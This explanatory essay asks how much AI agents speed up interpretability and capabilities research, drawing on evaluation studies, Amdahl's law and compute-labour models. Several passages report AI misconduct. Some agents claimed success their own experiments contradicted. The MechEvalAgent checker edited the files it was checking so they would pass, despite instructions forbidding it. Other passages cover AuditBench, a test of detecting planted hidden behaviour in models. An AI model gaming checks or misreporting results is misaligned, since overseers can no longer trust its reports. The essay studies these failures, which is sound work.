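| Generalisation | Does the finding hold for another model or new inputs? | Look for at least one example, in up to three attempts |

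The team tested MechEvalAgent on 30 studies. Ten were agents' attempts to reproduce known results, ten were agents' studies of open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm, and ten were human research projects. More than 90% of the studies failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. None of the 20 agent studies passed the check for error bars or significance tests, while 60% of the human projects did.

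Some of the failures were serious:

- An agent studying acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66, but the repeat gave 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so.
- An agent repeating the GPT-2 name study wrote that its results "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Its circuit kept −4.2% of the logit difference, so on its own the circuit slightly preferred the wrong name. The circuit in the 2022 study kept 87%.
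- An agent studying unanswerable questions called its circuit important, although switching off the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of switching off random components.

Bai and colleagues suspect that agents sometimes report conclusions they remember from published papers, which would explain the GPT-2 case. If so, recall can inflate benchmark scores and, more seriously, lead agents to report success when their own experiments have failed.

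### How good is the checker?

MechEvalAgent and three of the paper's authors went through the same checklist, and they agreed on more than 80% of the items. The authors worked by hand and took an average of 2.2 hours per study. Versions of MechEvalAgent that could not run the code, or could read only the report, agreed with the authors about 45% of the time. The full version found 67 of the 87 problems the authors had found, and 51 they had missed.

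The figure of 51 probably overstates MechEvalAgent's advantage, because the agent checked each study three times and recorded a failure if any run found one, whereas only one person reviewed each study. Some of the disagreements were also about taste, such as whether repeated blocks of code count as redundant.

These counts give a rough estimate of how many problems both people and MechEvalAgent missed. MechEvalAgent reported 118 problems and caught 77% of those that people had found. If it caught the same share of all problems, there were about 153 (118 / 0.77). People and MechEvalAgent together found 138, so they missed around 15. The estimate assumes that every reported problem was real and that problems hard for people to spot were no harder than others for MechEvalAgent. The second assumption is doubtful, so the true number missed could be much higher.

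Finding the problems that only people caught often required understanding what a claim covered. One agent reported that a neuron supported a model's handling of several languages, with a value of +0.13. A human reviewer noticed that the number came from a single translation task rather than the average over all tasks. In another case, a human reviewer criticised an agent for switching to a larger model without a reason, but MechEvalAgent read the code and found that the first model had failed to load.

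In early runs, MechEvalAgent itself sometimes edited the files it was checking to make them pass, although its instructions forbade this. Stricter instructions and limits on file access nearly stopped the edits. It still sometimes altered code it was supposed to copy exactly, and it tended to give a pass when the evidence was unclear.

Even an honest and repeatable study can support the wrong conclusion. An agent that studied GPT-2 using only ordinary sentences could not tell whether the middle heads pass on a name or a position. Another agent could repeat the study exactly and get the same ambiguous result. The generalisation check might not help either, since one successful example is enough to pass. Bai and colleagues' human reviewers objected when MechEvalAgent accepted that a new model's early layers did roughly the same thing as the original's.

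### Known answers, interventions and practical tasks

Tests with known answers, such as Khan and colleagues' benchmark of models built from programs, come closest to a unit test. These models have no well-known published analysis, so an agent is less likely to remember the answer. If the answers leak into training data, researchers can compile new models from new programs.

Such tests measure how reliable an agent is, but they can't show whether its next finding is true. HYVE, for example, earned at most 59% of the marks for its component descriptions, so a researcher should expect errors in its other work. A high score would be reassuring only if ordinary models resembled the test models. Someone has to judge whether they do, and the evidence so far is not encouraging, because the Gemini model that wrote the best descriptions on the benchmark did worst on a real circuit.

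Causal interventions test claims on the model itself. Researchers often judge a circuit by its faithfulness. They replace everything outside the circuit and measure how closely the model's output probabilities still match the original ones. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the more faithful of two circuits of equal size is really the better one. They counted a circuit as better if it more often gave the same answers as the full model on new prompts or, on the task of choosing a later year, more often gave a valid year.

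On four language-model tasks, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the algorithm used to find the circuits. The gap between the two circuits was usually small, averaging one or two percentage points. With 100 test prompts, many of these pairs were probably close to ties. The measure of which circuit was worse is also imperfect, because Geng and colleagues measured the circuits' answers with the rest of the model replaced as well.

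The choice of replacement can matter much more. When the team made controlled changes to the known circuit for choosing a later year and replaced everything else with zeros, selecting by faithfulness gave the worse of two circuits 53% of the time, and those circuits were worse by an average of 26 points. But zeros had worked better than values from other prompts when Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on tiny compiled transformers. No replacement seems right for every model, so a person has to choose one or check that the conclusion holds with several.

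Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to changes in the circuit's inputs when the rest of the model is altered. They chose 100 pairs that faithfulness had ranked wrongly and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits, which corrected the ranking in 96. Among circuits found by search algorithms, such errors were about twice as common in ordinary language models (18%) as in models with known answers (9%). The tasks also differed, but the gap is another reason to expect known-answer tests to overstate how well a method works.

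Practical tasks avoid some of these difficulties because they measure whether a finding or tool helps someone do something. Nanda argues for grounding interpretability in such tasks. In *AuditBench*, an agent that could only chat with a model identified the model's planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which wrote many text openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58%, while steering the model towards honesty reduced it to 22.3%.

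Without the comparison to plain chat, some interpretability tools would have looked more useful than they were. The result also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The text-opening tool reached 87% on one set of models that learned it from fictional documents, but helped much less with models that learned it from example conversations. Someone still has to decide which kind of training better represents a real hidden motive.

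*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) cites Orgad and colleagues' observation that few interpretability findings have led to concrete improvements in performance. Passing this practical test would not prove that an explanation is correct, since a detector can work well for reasons its builders misunderstand.

| Source of trust | What success supports | What a person still has to judge |
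|---|---|---|
| Model with a known answer | The agent can find mechanisms of that kind | Whether real models are similar enough |
| Causal intervention | The chosen components affect the output in the tested cases | What to use as a replacement, and which rival explanations to test |
| Practical task | The finding or tool helps with that task | Whether the task matters, and what simpler method to compare it with |

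### Is interpretability a "dream problem" for agents?

In a 2025 talk, Chenhao Tan called interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents. The experiments need only a model and some compute, researchers can test many claims causally, and software tools already exist. Tan argued that the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them, so automation would not advance the field unless researchers also automated some of the evaluation.

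An agent can switch off an attention head and see the effect within minutes, while a biologist might wait weeks for a comparable result. Software tools help, although both agents and people still lose time to missing packages and mismatched array sizes. Causal experiments can test a claim such as "this head affects the answer", but they can only partly test a complete explanation. They could not single out one algorithm even in the XOR networks, which are about as easy to test as a network can be.

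The second half also has good support. Agents have become better at running experiments since the talk, but the studies that Bai and colleagues examined contained many errors that readers of the reports would have missed. MechEvalAgent shows that software can do much of this checking. People then have to review the checker, and Tan acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to evaluate it properly. One could plant known errors in sound studies and count how many the checker finds, which would also reveal errors that human reviewers tend to miss.

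Agents are limited by their choice of experiments as well as by review. HYVE and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study chose weak experiments. Automated review could catch such weaknesses sooner, but someone would still have to design a better experiment.

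## How much faster does a whole study become?

Making coding ten times faster speeds up a whole study by much less than that, because the other steps still take time. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about adding processors to a computer. The formula named after him applies to any process whose steps happen in sequence.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a study takes T hours, and step i takes a share pᵢ of that time. The shares add up to 1. If agents make step i faster by a factor sᵢ, the step now takes pᵢT/sᵢ hours. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the overall speed-up:

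S = T / Σ(pᵢT/sᵢ) = 1 / Σ(pᵢ/sᵢ).

If a step with share p does not get faster, S cannot exceed 1/p. A study that spends a quarter of its time on such a step can become at most four times faster, even if everything else takes no time.

The shares must come from before the team used agents. A team that already uses them can only observe its present shares, qᵢ, so it needs a different formula. An hour now spent on step i would once have taken sᵢ hours, so S = Σqᵢsᵢ. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours a day coding with an agent and four in meetings. If the agent makes coding four times faster, the day's work would once have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours, so the researcher is 2.5 times faster overall. If the day was instead split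 evenly before the researcher used the agent, the same eight hours of work now take 1 + 4 = 5 hours, and the speed-up is only 1.6.

### A worked example

This example uses an invented study that takes 100 hours without agents. The speed-ups for each task are also guesses, chosen to fit the evidence that agents help a lot with code, less with inputs and hypotheses, and least with interpretation.

| Step | Hours without agents | Speed-up | Hours with agents |
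|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | 15 | 3 | 5 |
| Stimuli | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| Coding | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| Waiting for hardware | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Interpretation and checking | 30 | 1.5 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 2.4 | 41 |

Without agents, coding and interpretation are equally large bottlenecks, since doubling the speed of either saves 15 hours. With agents, interpretation takes up almost half of the remaining time. Doubling coding speed again would save only an hour and a half. Doubling hardware speed would cut the total to 36 hours, and doubling interpretation speed would cut it to 31.

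The total depends much more on the guess about interpretation than on the guess about coding. If agents made coding 5 times faster instead of 10, the study would take 44 hours, and at 20 times faster it would take 39.5. With no speed-up in interpretation, the study would take 51 hours, and with a threefold speed-up it would take 31. Researchers have much better measurements of how fast agents write code than of how much agents help people reach sound conclusions.

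Compute can be the bottleneck in other studies. Suppose a project trains new dictionaries of features, and its 100 hours consist of 6 for hypotheses, 5 for stimuli, 20 for coding, 48 for waiting and 21 for interpretation. The waiting is enough for three 16-hour training runs, each about as long as the one reported for the Llama-3.2-1B transcoder. With the same speed-ups, the two studies compare as follows:

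| | Worked example | Dictionary project |
|---|---|---|
| Without agents | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| With agents | 41 hours | 67 hours |
| With agents and hardware twice as fast | 36 hours | 43 hours |
| With agents and interpretation twice as fast | 31 hours | 60 hours |

Agents make the dictionary project only 1.5 times faster, and after that, faster hardware would help far more than faster interpretation. With these speed-ups, compute is the bigger bottleneck whenever the original waiting time is more than two-thirds of the original interpretation time, whereas without agents it would have to be longer than the interpretation time. Agents therefore make compute the bigger bottleneck in more studies, because they speed up interpretation a little and don't speed up hardware.

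### What measured time savings leave out

There is little published data on how interpretability researchers divide their time. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) reports a survey of 31 PhD students in computer systems research, a neighbouring field. The students spent 21.5% of their time designing algorithms and 20.1% evaluating them, the two stages the paper proposes to automate. If both stages took no time, a project would go about 1.7 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.416)).

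Larger figures usually cover only the tasks that people give to agents. METR analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from January 2026, produced by seven of its technical staff. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time was about 1.5 to 13 times the time actually spent, depending on the person. METR treats these ratios as soft upper bounds on the real gain, partly because staff used the agent only where they expected it to help.

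They also used it for work they would otherwise have skipped. Without AI, one staff member would not have done the equivalent of 3.5 pieces of work in a sample of eight. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the estimated time the whole sample would have taken without AI. If that extra work were worth nothing, a tenfold saving would shrink to about fivefold. An interpretability researcher could easily overstate the saving in the same way, by counting the dozens of extra plots and side experiments an agent produces as time saved.

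### One study or many

Amdahl's law describes how long one study takes, not how many studies a team can finish. Extra agents can work on other studies, but they cannot shorten a chain of steps that must happen in order. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* illustrates this with a robot factory. No number of engineers will double the factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they first have to find and implement the improvements.

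Suppose one researcher works 40 hours a week and does all the interpretation and checking in the worked example, at 20 hours per study. The researcher can then finish at most two studies a week:

studies per week = the smaller of 40n/41 and 40/20,

where n is the number of studies running in parallel, each taking 41 working hours. One study at a time gives 0.98 a week and two give 1.95. A third adds almost nothing, because the researcher's hours are full.

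This ceiling is still five times the output without agents, which was one study every two and a half weeks. Output can therefore grow about twice as much as the speed of a single study. The ceiling drops if the researcher has other work to do. If the researcher is also needed for the five hours spent on hypotheses, because someone has to choose among the agent's suggestions, each study takes 25 hours of human time and the ceiling is 1.6 studies a week.

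The bottleneck for speed can differ from the bottleneck for output. In the dictionary project, each study needs 48 hours on the hardware and 14 hours of interpretation. A machine running 168 hours a week can handle 3.5 studies, but the researcher has time to interpret only 2.9. So faster hardware would shorten each study the most, but the researcher's time would still limit how many get finished.

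The ceiling also depends on how thoroughly each study is checked. Bai and colleagues' reviewers needed 2.2 hours per study to go through their checklist by hand. At that pace, a researcher could check about 18 studies a week, but would mainly learn whether each one was consistent and repeatable. Deciding whether a study's conclusion is right and what to do next would take longer.

### Validation debt

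If agents produce five studies a week and the researcher can review two, the backlog grows by three a week. After ten weeks it contains 30 studies, which would take the researcher 600 hours, or 15 weeks, to review. Goodfire calls this kind of backlog "validation debt" and reports that the time people need for checking is increasingly the bottleneck on its projects.

Goodfire distinguishes deep debt, which comes from software, from shallow debt, which comes from experiments. Agents can build an application so complex that people no longer understand it well enough to change it themselves, so they have to keep using agents. With experiments, a researcher can leave a result about one attention head unread and still study another.

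Unread experimental results do little harm as long as nobody builds on them. Goodfire often launches several follow-up experiments in parallel after a first success, and agents propose surprisingly good ones. But if the first success came from a bug, all the follow-ups may be useless, and someone has to trace which later conclusions relied on it. Reviewing the results that other work depends on would prevent most of this, even if the rest stay unread.

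A long queue can also make reviewers less careful. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) also identifies checking as the current bottleneck in scientific work, and it describes "automation complacency", the tendency to confirm an automated system's decisions instead of questioning them. A tired reviewer could approve four studies a week instead of two, but only by accepting weaker evidence.

### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

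The most detailed figures on review as a limit come from Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) reported that by August, agents working interactively with employees were putting in six hours for every human hour. The ratio excludes fully autonomous agents, according to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026). The researchers drew on usage logs, surveys, calendars, output measures and 17 long interviews.

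Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce. Their evidence includes the finding that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input (reported in Fortune by Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*). By Amdahl's law, doubling the agents' speed would shorten a typical session by only 10%, while halving people's response time would shorten it by 40%.

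But idle agents may not be a problem. A person who opens ten sessions and can attend to only one at a time will leave most of them waiting, even when that person is fully busy. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Letting agents wait may be sensible because they cost so much less per hour than people.

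The volume of output is better evidence of a limit. The study estimates how long it would take to read everything an employee's agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein reports 12 hours in marketing, 43 in finance and 424 in engineering and research. The last figure corresponds to about 6.4 million words. An engineer who spent ten hours a week reading would see just over 2% of it, so engineers must rely on tests, summaries and other agents to decide what deserves attention. Agents are not yet good at deciding this for them. One engineer complained that agents ask for help with trivial problems as urgently as with serious ones.

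Employees now spend more of their time managing agents. The share of interactive sessions spent on "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools to track them, rose from 10% to 22%. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, though Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of this to the company's growth. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this work unless it is added as a new step. If managing agents took an extra five hours in the worked example, the study would take 46 hours and the speed-up would fall from 2.4 to 2.2.

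Despite the limit on attention, software engineers submitted five times as many code changes as they had six months earlier. For the reasons METR gives, this does not mean they produced five times as much useful software, but the company had evidently not yet reached a fixed limit on output.

### Why interpretability may differ

The company-wide figures cover sales, legal and finance staff as well as researchers. Even "engineering and research" includes a lot of software work, where engineers can accept a change because it passes the tests, without anyone reading it closely. Interpretability has few such tests, so people may have to check a larger share of what agents produce.

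How much faster a study becomes also depends on what the team is studying. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's team now concentrates on monitoring models for misaligned reasoning they don't express in words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Some of this work follows real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and systems. Such an investigation often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and the team has to explain the causes to the public. A wrong answer could do more harm than a bug that the next test run would catch, so each result justifies more hours of checking.

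Other differences would make people less of a bottleneck. An agent that spends a day training a dictionary is waiting for hardware, not for a person, so the idle time due to people could be well below 80%. A university group also has fewer chips than Anthropic and may reach its compute limit long before its researchers run out of time to read results. The Anthropic study shows that human attention can become scarce when agents are plentiful, but its figures are a poor guide to how scarce it is in a particular interpretability team.

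### What would raise the ceiling?

Better agents should need less checking and correction, but someone still has to tell them what to do. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, separates these kinds of effort in a simple model. A task consists of E decisions. In a fraction ν of them, the agent cannot predict what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. Total human effort is

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E,

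where c_v, c_c and c_d are the effort per decision of verifying the output, correcting errors and dividing up the work.

Liang's simulations leave out the last term. In one simulation, 30% of the decisions are new to the agent, and it gets 30% of those and 95% of the routine ones right. Human effort is 0.84 units per decision, where one unit is the effort of specifying one decision. A much better agent, which gets 70% of the new decisions and 99% of the routine ones right and catches most of its own errors, reduces this to 0.36. Specification takes 0.30 units in both cases, and almost all the savings come from having fewer errors to correct.

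In this model, twice the work always takes twice the human effort. Liang acknowledges that this follows from the model's assumptions and describes how it could fail. An agent that learns what the researcher wants during a task would need fewer instructions as the task goes on. One high-level instruction can also settle many smaller decisions. For example, an interpretability researcher can tell an agent once to test every feature on matched controls, instead of repeating the instruction for each feature.

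Automatic checks can remove most of the verification, as public benchmarks did in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). If a benchmark cut the 30 hours of interpretation in the worked example to one hour, the study would take 22 hours, making it 4.5 times faster. One researcher could then review 40 studies a week, but a single machine could run only about 17, so compute would limit both speed and output.

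### Where the model fails

Amdahl's law assumes that each step finishes before the next begins, but real steps overlap. In the worked example, a researcher who interprets early results during the ten hours of waiting could finish in 31 hours instead of 41. In the dictionary project, the researcher could start each 16-hour training run at 5 p.m. and have the results by 9 a.m. The three runs would then take up no working hours, leaving 19 hours of work, 14 of them interpretation. Interpretation would again be the bottleneck in working hours, although the project would still take at least three nights.

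The law also assumes that the amount of work in each step stays fixed. When experiments take less effort, researchers can run one instead of thinking hard about whether it is worth running. The machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, whom Willison (2026) quotes, used to build a rough test of a new idea personally or ask a student to. Now a first answer comes back "basically for free, in terms of human effort", after a few days of GPU time. In the worked example, an agent would take 9 hours to code tests for three hypotheses, compared with 90 by hand. A team could try all three and spend less time choosing, but three sets of results take longer to read than one, which adds to the step that is already slowest.

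Good judgment can replace experiments too. *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a forum discussion about automating AI research, includes the standard argument that if agents barely help with 1% of the work, progress can become at most about 100 times faster. The commenter who makes it adds that an AI with superhuman skill at choosing experiments could partly make up for slow steps elsewhere. If its choices halved the number of runs a study needed, the waiting time would halve without faster hardware.

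Errors, however, reduce the speed-up because they send a study back to an earlier step, and they become more likely as a task gets longer. Liang calculates that an agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. If a fraction f of attempts fail and must start over, a study takes 1/(1 − f) attempts on average. Suppose 20% of attempts fail without agents and 50% fail with them. The average study then takes 125 hours without agents and 82 with them, so the speed-up falls from 2.4 to 1.5.

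More checking can therefore make a study finish sooner. If five extra hours of checking the agent's plan and code reduced the failure rate from 50% to 20%, each attempt would take 46 hours, but the average study would take only 57.5 hours. This calculation includes only errors that someone catches. If a wrong result passes review, the study appears to have finished in 41 hours, and the time is lost later, in studies that rely on that result.

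## Does capabilities research gain more from automation?

Capabilities research aims to make AI models better at tasks. Its progress can be measured with a clear score more often than progress in interpretability can, so agents can do more of the work without waiting for a person to judge the results. But its experiments usually need far more compute. Which field gains more from automation depends on whether limited compute slows capabilities research more than the need for human judgment slows interpretability.

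### Scores, compute and mistakes

Many capabilities projects have a ready-made score, such as how well a model predicts text or how fast a piece of code runs. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a forum post about which improvements AI can find, reports that an AI method called TTT-Discover beat the best human versions of a GPU program by more than 15%. The program is used in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, and timing it was enough to show the improvement. Interpretability researchers have scores for building probes and finding features, but not for explaining an unfamiliar behaviour. Capabilities research also has parts without a score, such as deciding which ability to work on next.

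Capabilities experiments usually need far more compute than interpretability experiments. Patching every head in Gemma 2 9B takes less than two minutes on one H100. Training DeepSeek V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, so testing a new training method at a thousandth of that scale would take about 2,800 chip-hours. Some capabilities work, such as improving prompts, needs little compute, and some interpretability work, such as training a cross-layer transcoder for a frontier-sized model, needs a great deal. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of the year was $8.9 billion. Most of that went on research and development, and less than a third on serving customers.

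Mistakes also have different consequences in the two fields. If a training method doesn't work, the team finds out when the next model fails to improve. It may have wasted a lot of compute by then, though teams usually test at small scale first. A wrong explanation of a model's behaviour may go unnoticed until a company has released a dangerous model because of it.

Suppose one result in ten is wrong. If acting on a wrong result wastes $10,000 of training, a check that catches every error is worth up to $1,000, or about 7 hours of a researcher's time at $150 an hour. If acting on the wrong result causes $1 million of damage, the check is worth up to $100,000, or about 670 hours. Agents speed up a study much less when it needs that much human checking. The same applies to a capabilities result that a company uses to decide whether a model is safe to release.

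### How far can labour replace compute?

If agents supply far more labour but the amount of compute stays the same, the gain depends on how well labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply the standard constant-elasticity formula to AI research:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

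F is the effective research effort, K is the compute available for research, and L is the labour of people and AI systems. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters.

If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so researchers can make up for scarce compute by planning experiments more carefully or running them at a smaller scale. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and extra researchers soon have too little compute to test their ideas. At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

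Let K and L both start at 1, with equal weights (γ = 0.5), so that F is also 1. Labour then rises to 900 while compute stays at 1. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and

F = 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/900) = 2.0.

With σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and

F = (0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √900)² = 15.5² = 240.

| σ | Research effort after a 900-fold rise in labour |
|---|---|
| 0 (labour cannot replace compute at all) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 30 |
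| 2 | 240 |
| 2.58 | About 300 |

The weight of compute, γ, matters too. At σ = 0.5, the formula has the same form as Amdahl's law, and no amount of labour can raise F above 1/γ. If γ is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the same 900-fold rise in labour multiplies effort by 9.9 instead of 2. This would favour interpretability, where many experiments need little compute. But the calculation assumes agents can do all the work people do. If they can't supply good judgment, judgment is another scarce input and limits the gain as compute does.

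More research effort does not speed up progress by the same factor. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the quality of a company's algorithms, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ.

Here θ is a constant, φ describes whether new improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms get better, and λ is at most 1 because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. With λ = 0.5, a 240-fold rise in effort makes progress only 15.5 times faster.

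Capabilities research also has a feedback loop. Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers improve the algorithms further. Whitfill and Wu work out when this loop could cause explosive growth without new chips. If σ is above 1, explosive growth requires φ + λ > 1, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, it requires φ > 1, which they find fairly implausible. Interpretability research does not drive this loop directly, but interpretability teams can use the extra AI researchers too.

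### What companies' choices suggest

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company should use more compute per employee, and the size of the increase indicates σ. For example, if σ is 2.58 and the relative price of compute halves, compute per employee should rise about sixfold.

Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. But frontier models grew during those years, so an experiment close to the frontier needed more and more compute. When Whitfill and Wu replaced compute with the number of such experiments a company could afford, their estimate fell to −0.10. The formula does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace frontier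 experiments at all.

The data are too weak to decide between these estimates. They consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu assumed, from one report of how OpenAI split its spending in 2024, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of possible frontier experiments, and they warn that it could badly distort the second estimate. A later model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), treats research tasks as complements and notes that compute for experiments may be a strong complement to labour, but this is an assumption, not a new measurement.

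The choice between the two versions also matters for interpretability. If frontier models become ten times larger, an auditor who has to examine the newest model needs about ten times as much compute, while a researcher can still study a small open model with the same compute as before. Cheap labour should therefore help work on general methods more than work on the latest models.

### What laboratory researchers expected

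Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The researchers imagined replacing each employee of their company with 30 AI copies that had the same skills but thought 30 times faster. This would give 900 times as much labour, while compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate.

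Most of them named the running time of experiments as the main limit. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. Their estimates of the overall effect still differed widely:

| Researcher | Speed-up of a past project | Speed-up of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 1.5× to 3× |
| 2 | 2× to 10× | 3.3× |
| 3 | 8× to 11×, possibly much more | 20× |
| 4 | 10× | 2.5× to 10× |
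| 5 | No estimate | 3× to 10× |

The last column contains ranges mostly because estimates varied with the period of progress considered. Researcher 4, for instance, expected three years of progress to take less than four months, but ten years of progress to take three or four years.

If progress rises in proportion to effort, a 2- to 20-fold gain from 900 times the labour corresponds to a σ between 0.5 and about 0.93 in the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights. So these researchers expected compute and labour to be complements, but much less strict ones than in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. The sample was small, with five people whom Forethought found through its own professional contacts. Forethought considers their views most typical of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

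The interviews also suggest that small experiments would gain more from automation than large ones, because coding takes up most of the time they take. This would favor interpretability, where most experiments are small. Capabilities researchers can also replace some, but not all, large experiments with small ones. For example, training on human feedback may not help GPT-2 even though it helps GPT-3.

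They disagreed most about the value of better decisions. One expected experiments to finish only 10% to 15% sooner if AI researchers designed them better, while two others expected at least a twofold speed-up. One of the sceptics argued that good researchers already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do.

### Do agents now choose better experiments?

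In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in October 2026 on eight research tasks, including choosing training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model under test described each experiment to a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, which did all the coding, ran the experiment on a single H100, and reported the results. The model then chose the next experiment. Each run could use up to 40 hours of GPU time and last up to 120 hours.

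The 24 human experts worked with the same coding agent and the same limits. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much compute the expert and the model needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours / model's GPU-hours.

If an expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay.

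The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The quality of the models' final results has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The models' speed at matching the experts is therefore improving faster than their ability to surpass them.

A high multiplier is valuable when compute is scarce, because it has the same effect as more compute. In the example with σ = 0.5 and 900 times the labour, raising K from 1 to 2.3 lifts research effort from 2.0 to 4.6. Doubling the labour instead would leave research effort at 2.0. This assumes that the skill carries over to frontier research, where experiments are much larger and many run in parallel.

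Models' advantage may not carry over fully to work without a score. Jaffe and Sherburn made harder versions of four tasks by hiding the scoring method and the data used to calculate scores during the run. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with only four tasks, and the experts in the comparison had been able to see their scores. Still, explaining an unfamiliar behaviour is more like the harder versions, so models probably have less of an advantage there.

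Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest human participants first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

### Tuning a method or inventing one

The TasteVal tasks rewarded skilful use of known ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the models' submissions, and none contained an essential component new to the literature. No human expert's submission did either, so the benchmark does not show whether people are better at inventing methods.

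Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) addresses this more directly by testing whether two models could find a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. This is consistent with TasteVal, because a model can improve known methods efficiently and still fail to invent a new one. The comparison is also demanding, since most human researchers would not have invented that method either. The test covered only one method and two models, both older than Opus 5.5, so it cannot show how often agents will succeed at this.

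AI lab researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) had expected something similar. They considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas. How much the difficulty of automating ideas slows capabilities research depends on how much progress comes from new ideas. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, a new training algorithm called Muon cut the time by 21% in October 2024. People invented Muon, though AI systems have contributed to four of the contest's recent improvements. If capabilities research depends mainly on inventions like Muon, it faces a shortage of good ideas much like the one in interpretability.

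### How much of the work AI leads at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies track how they divide their compute, how much of their research AI does, and how well people oversee the agents doing it. Anthropic published its own figures for each, partly to inform proposals to slow development.

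For the first measure, Anthropic used a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person only supervises. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

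To calculate these shares, Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. AI therefore judged its own contribution, and it may read results too optimistically, as other agents have.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan replied that delegating tasks is not the same as making faster progress. Simple arithmetic supports this. If the 26% of the work that Claude leads had taken 26% of the time and now took none, all the work together would go only 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be smaller if people now spend time supervising that work, or larger because Claude also helps with most of the rest.

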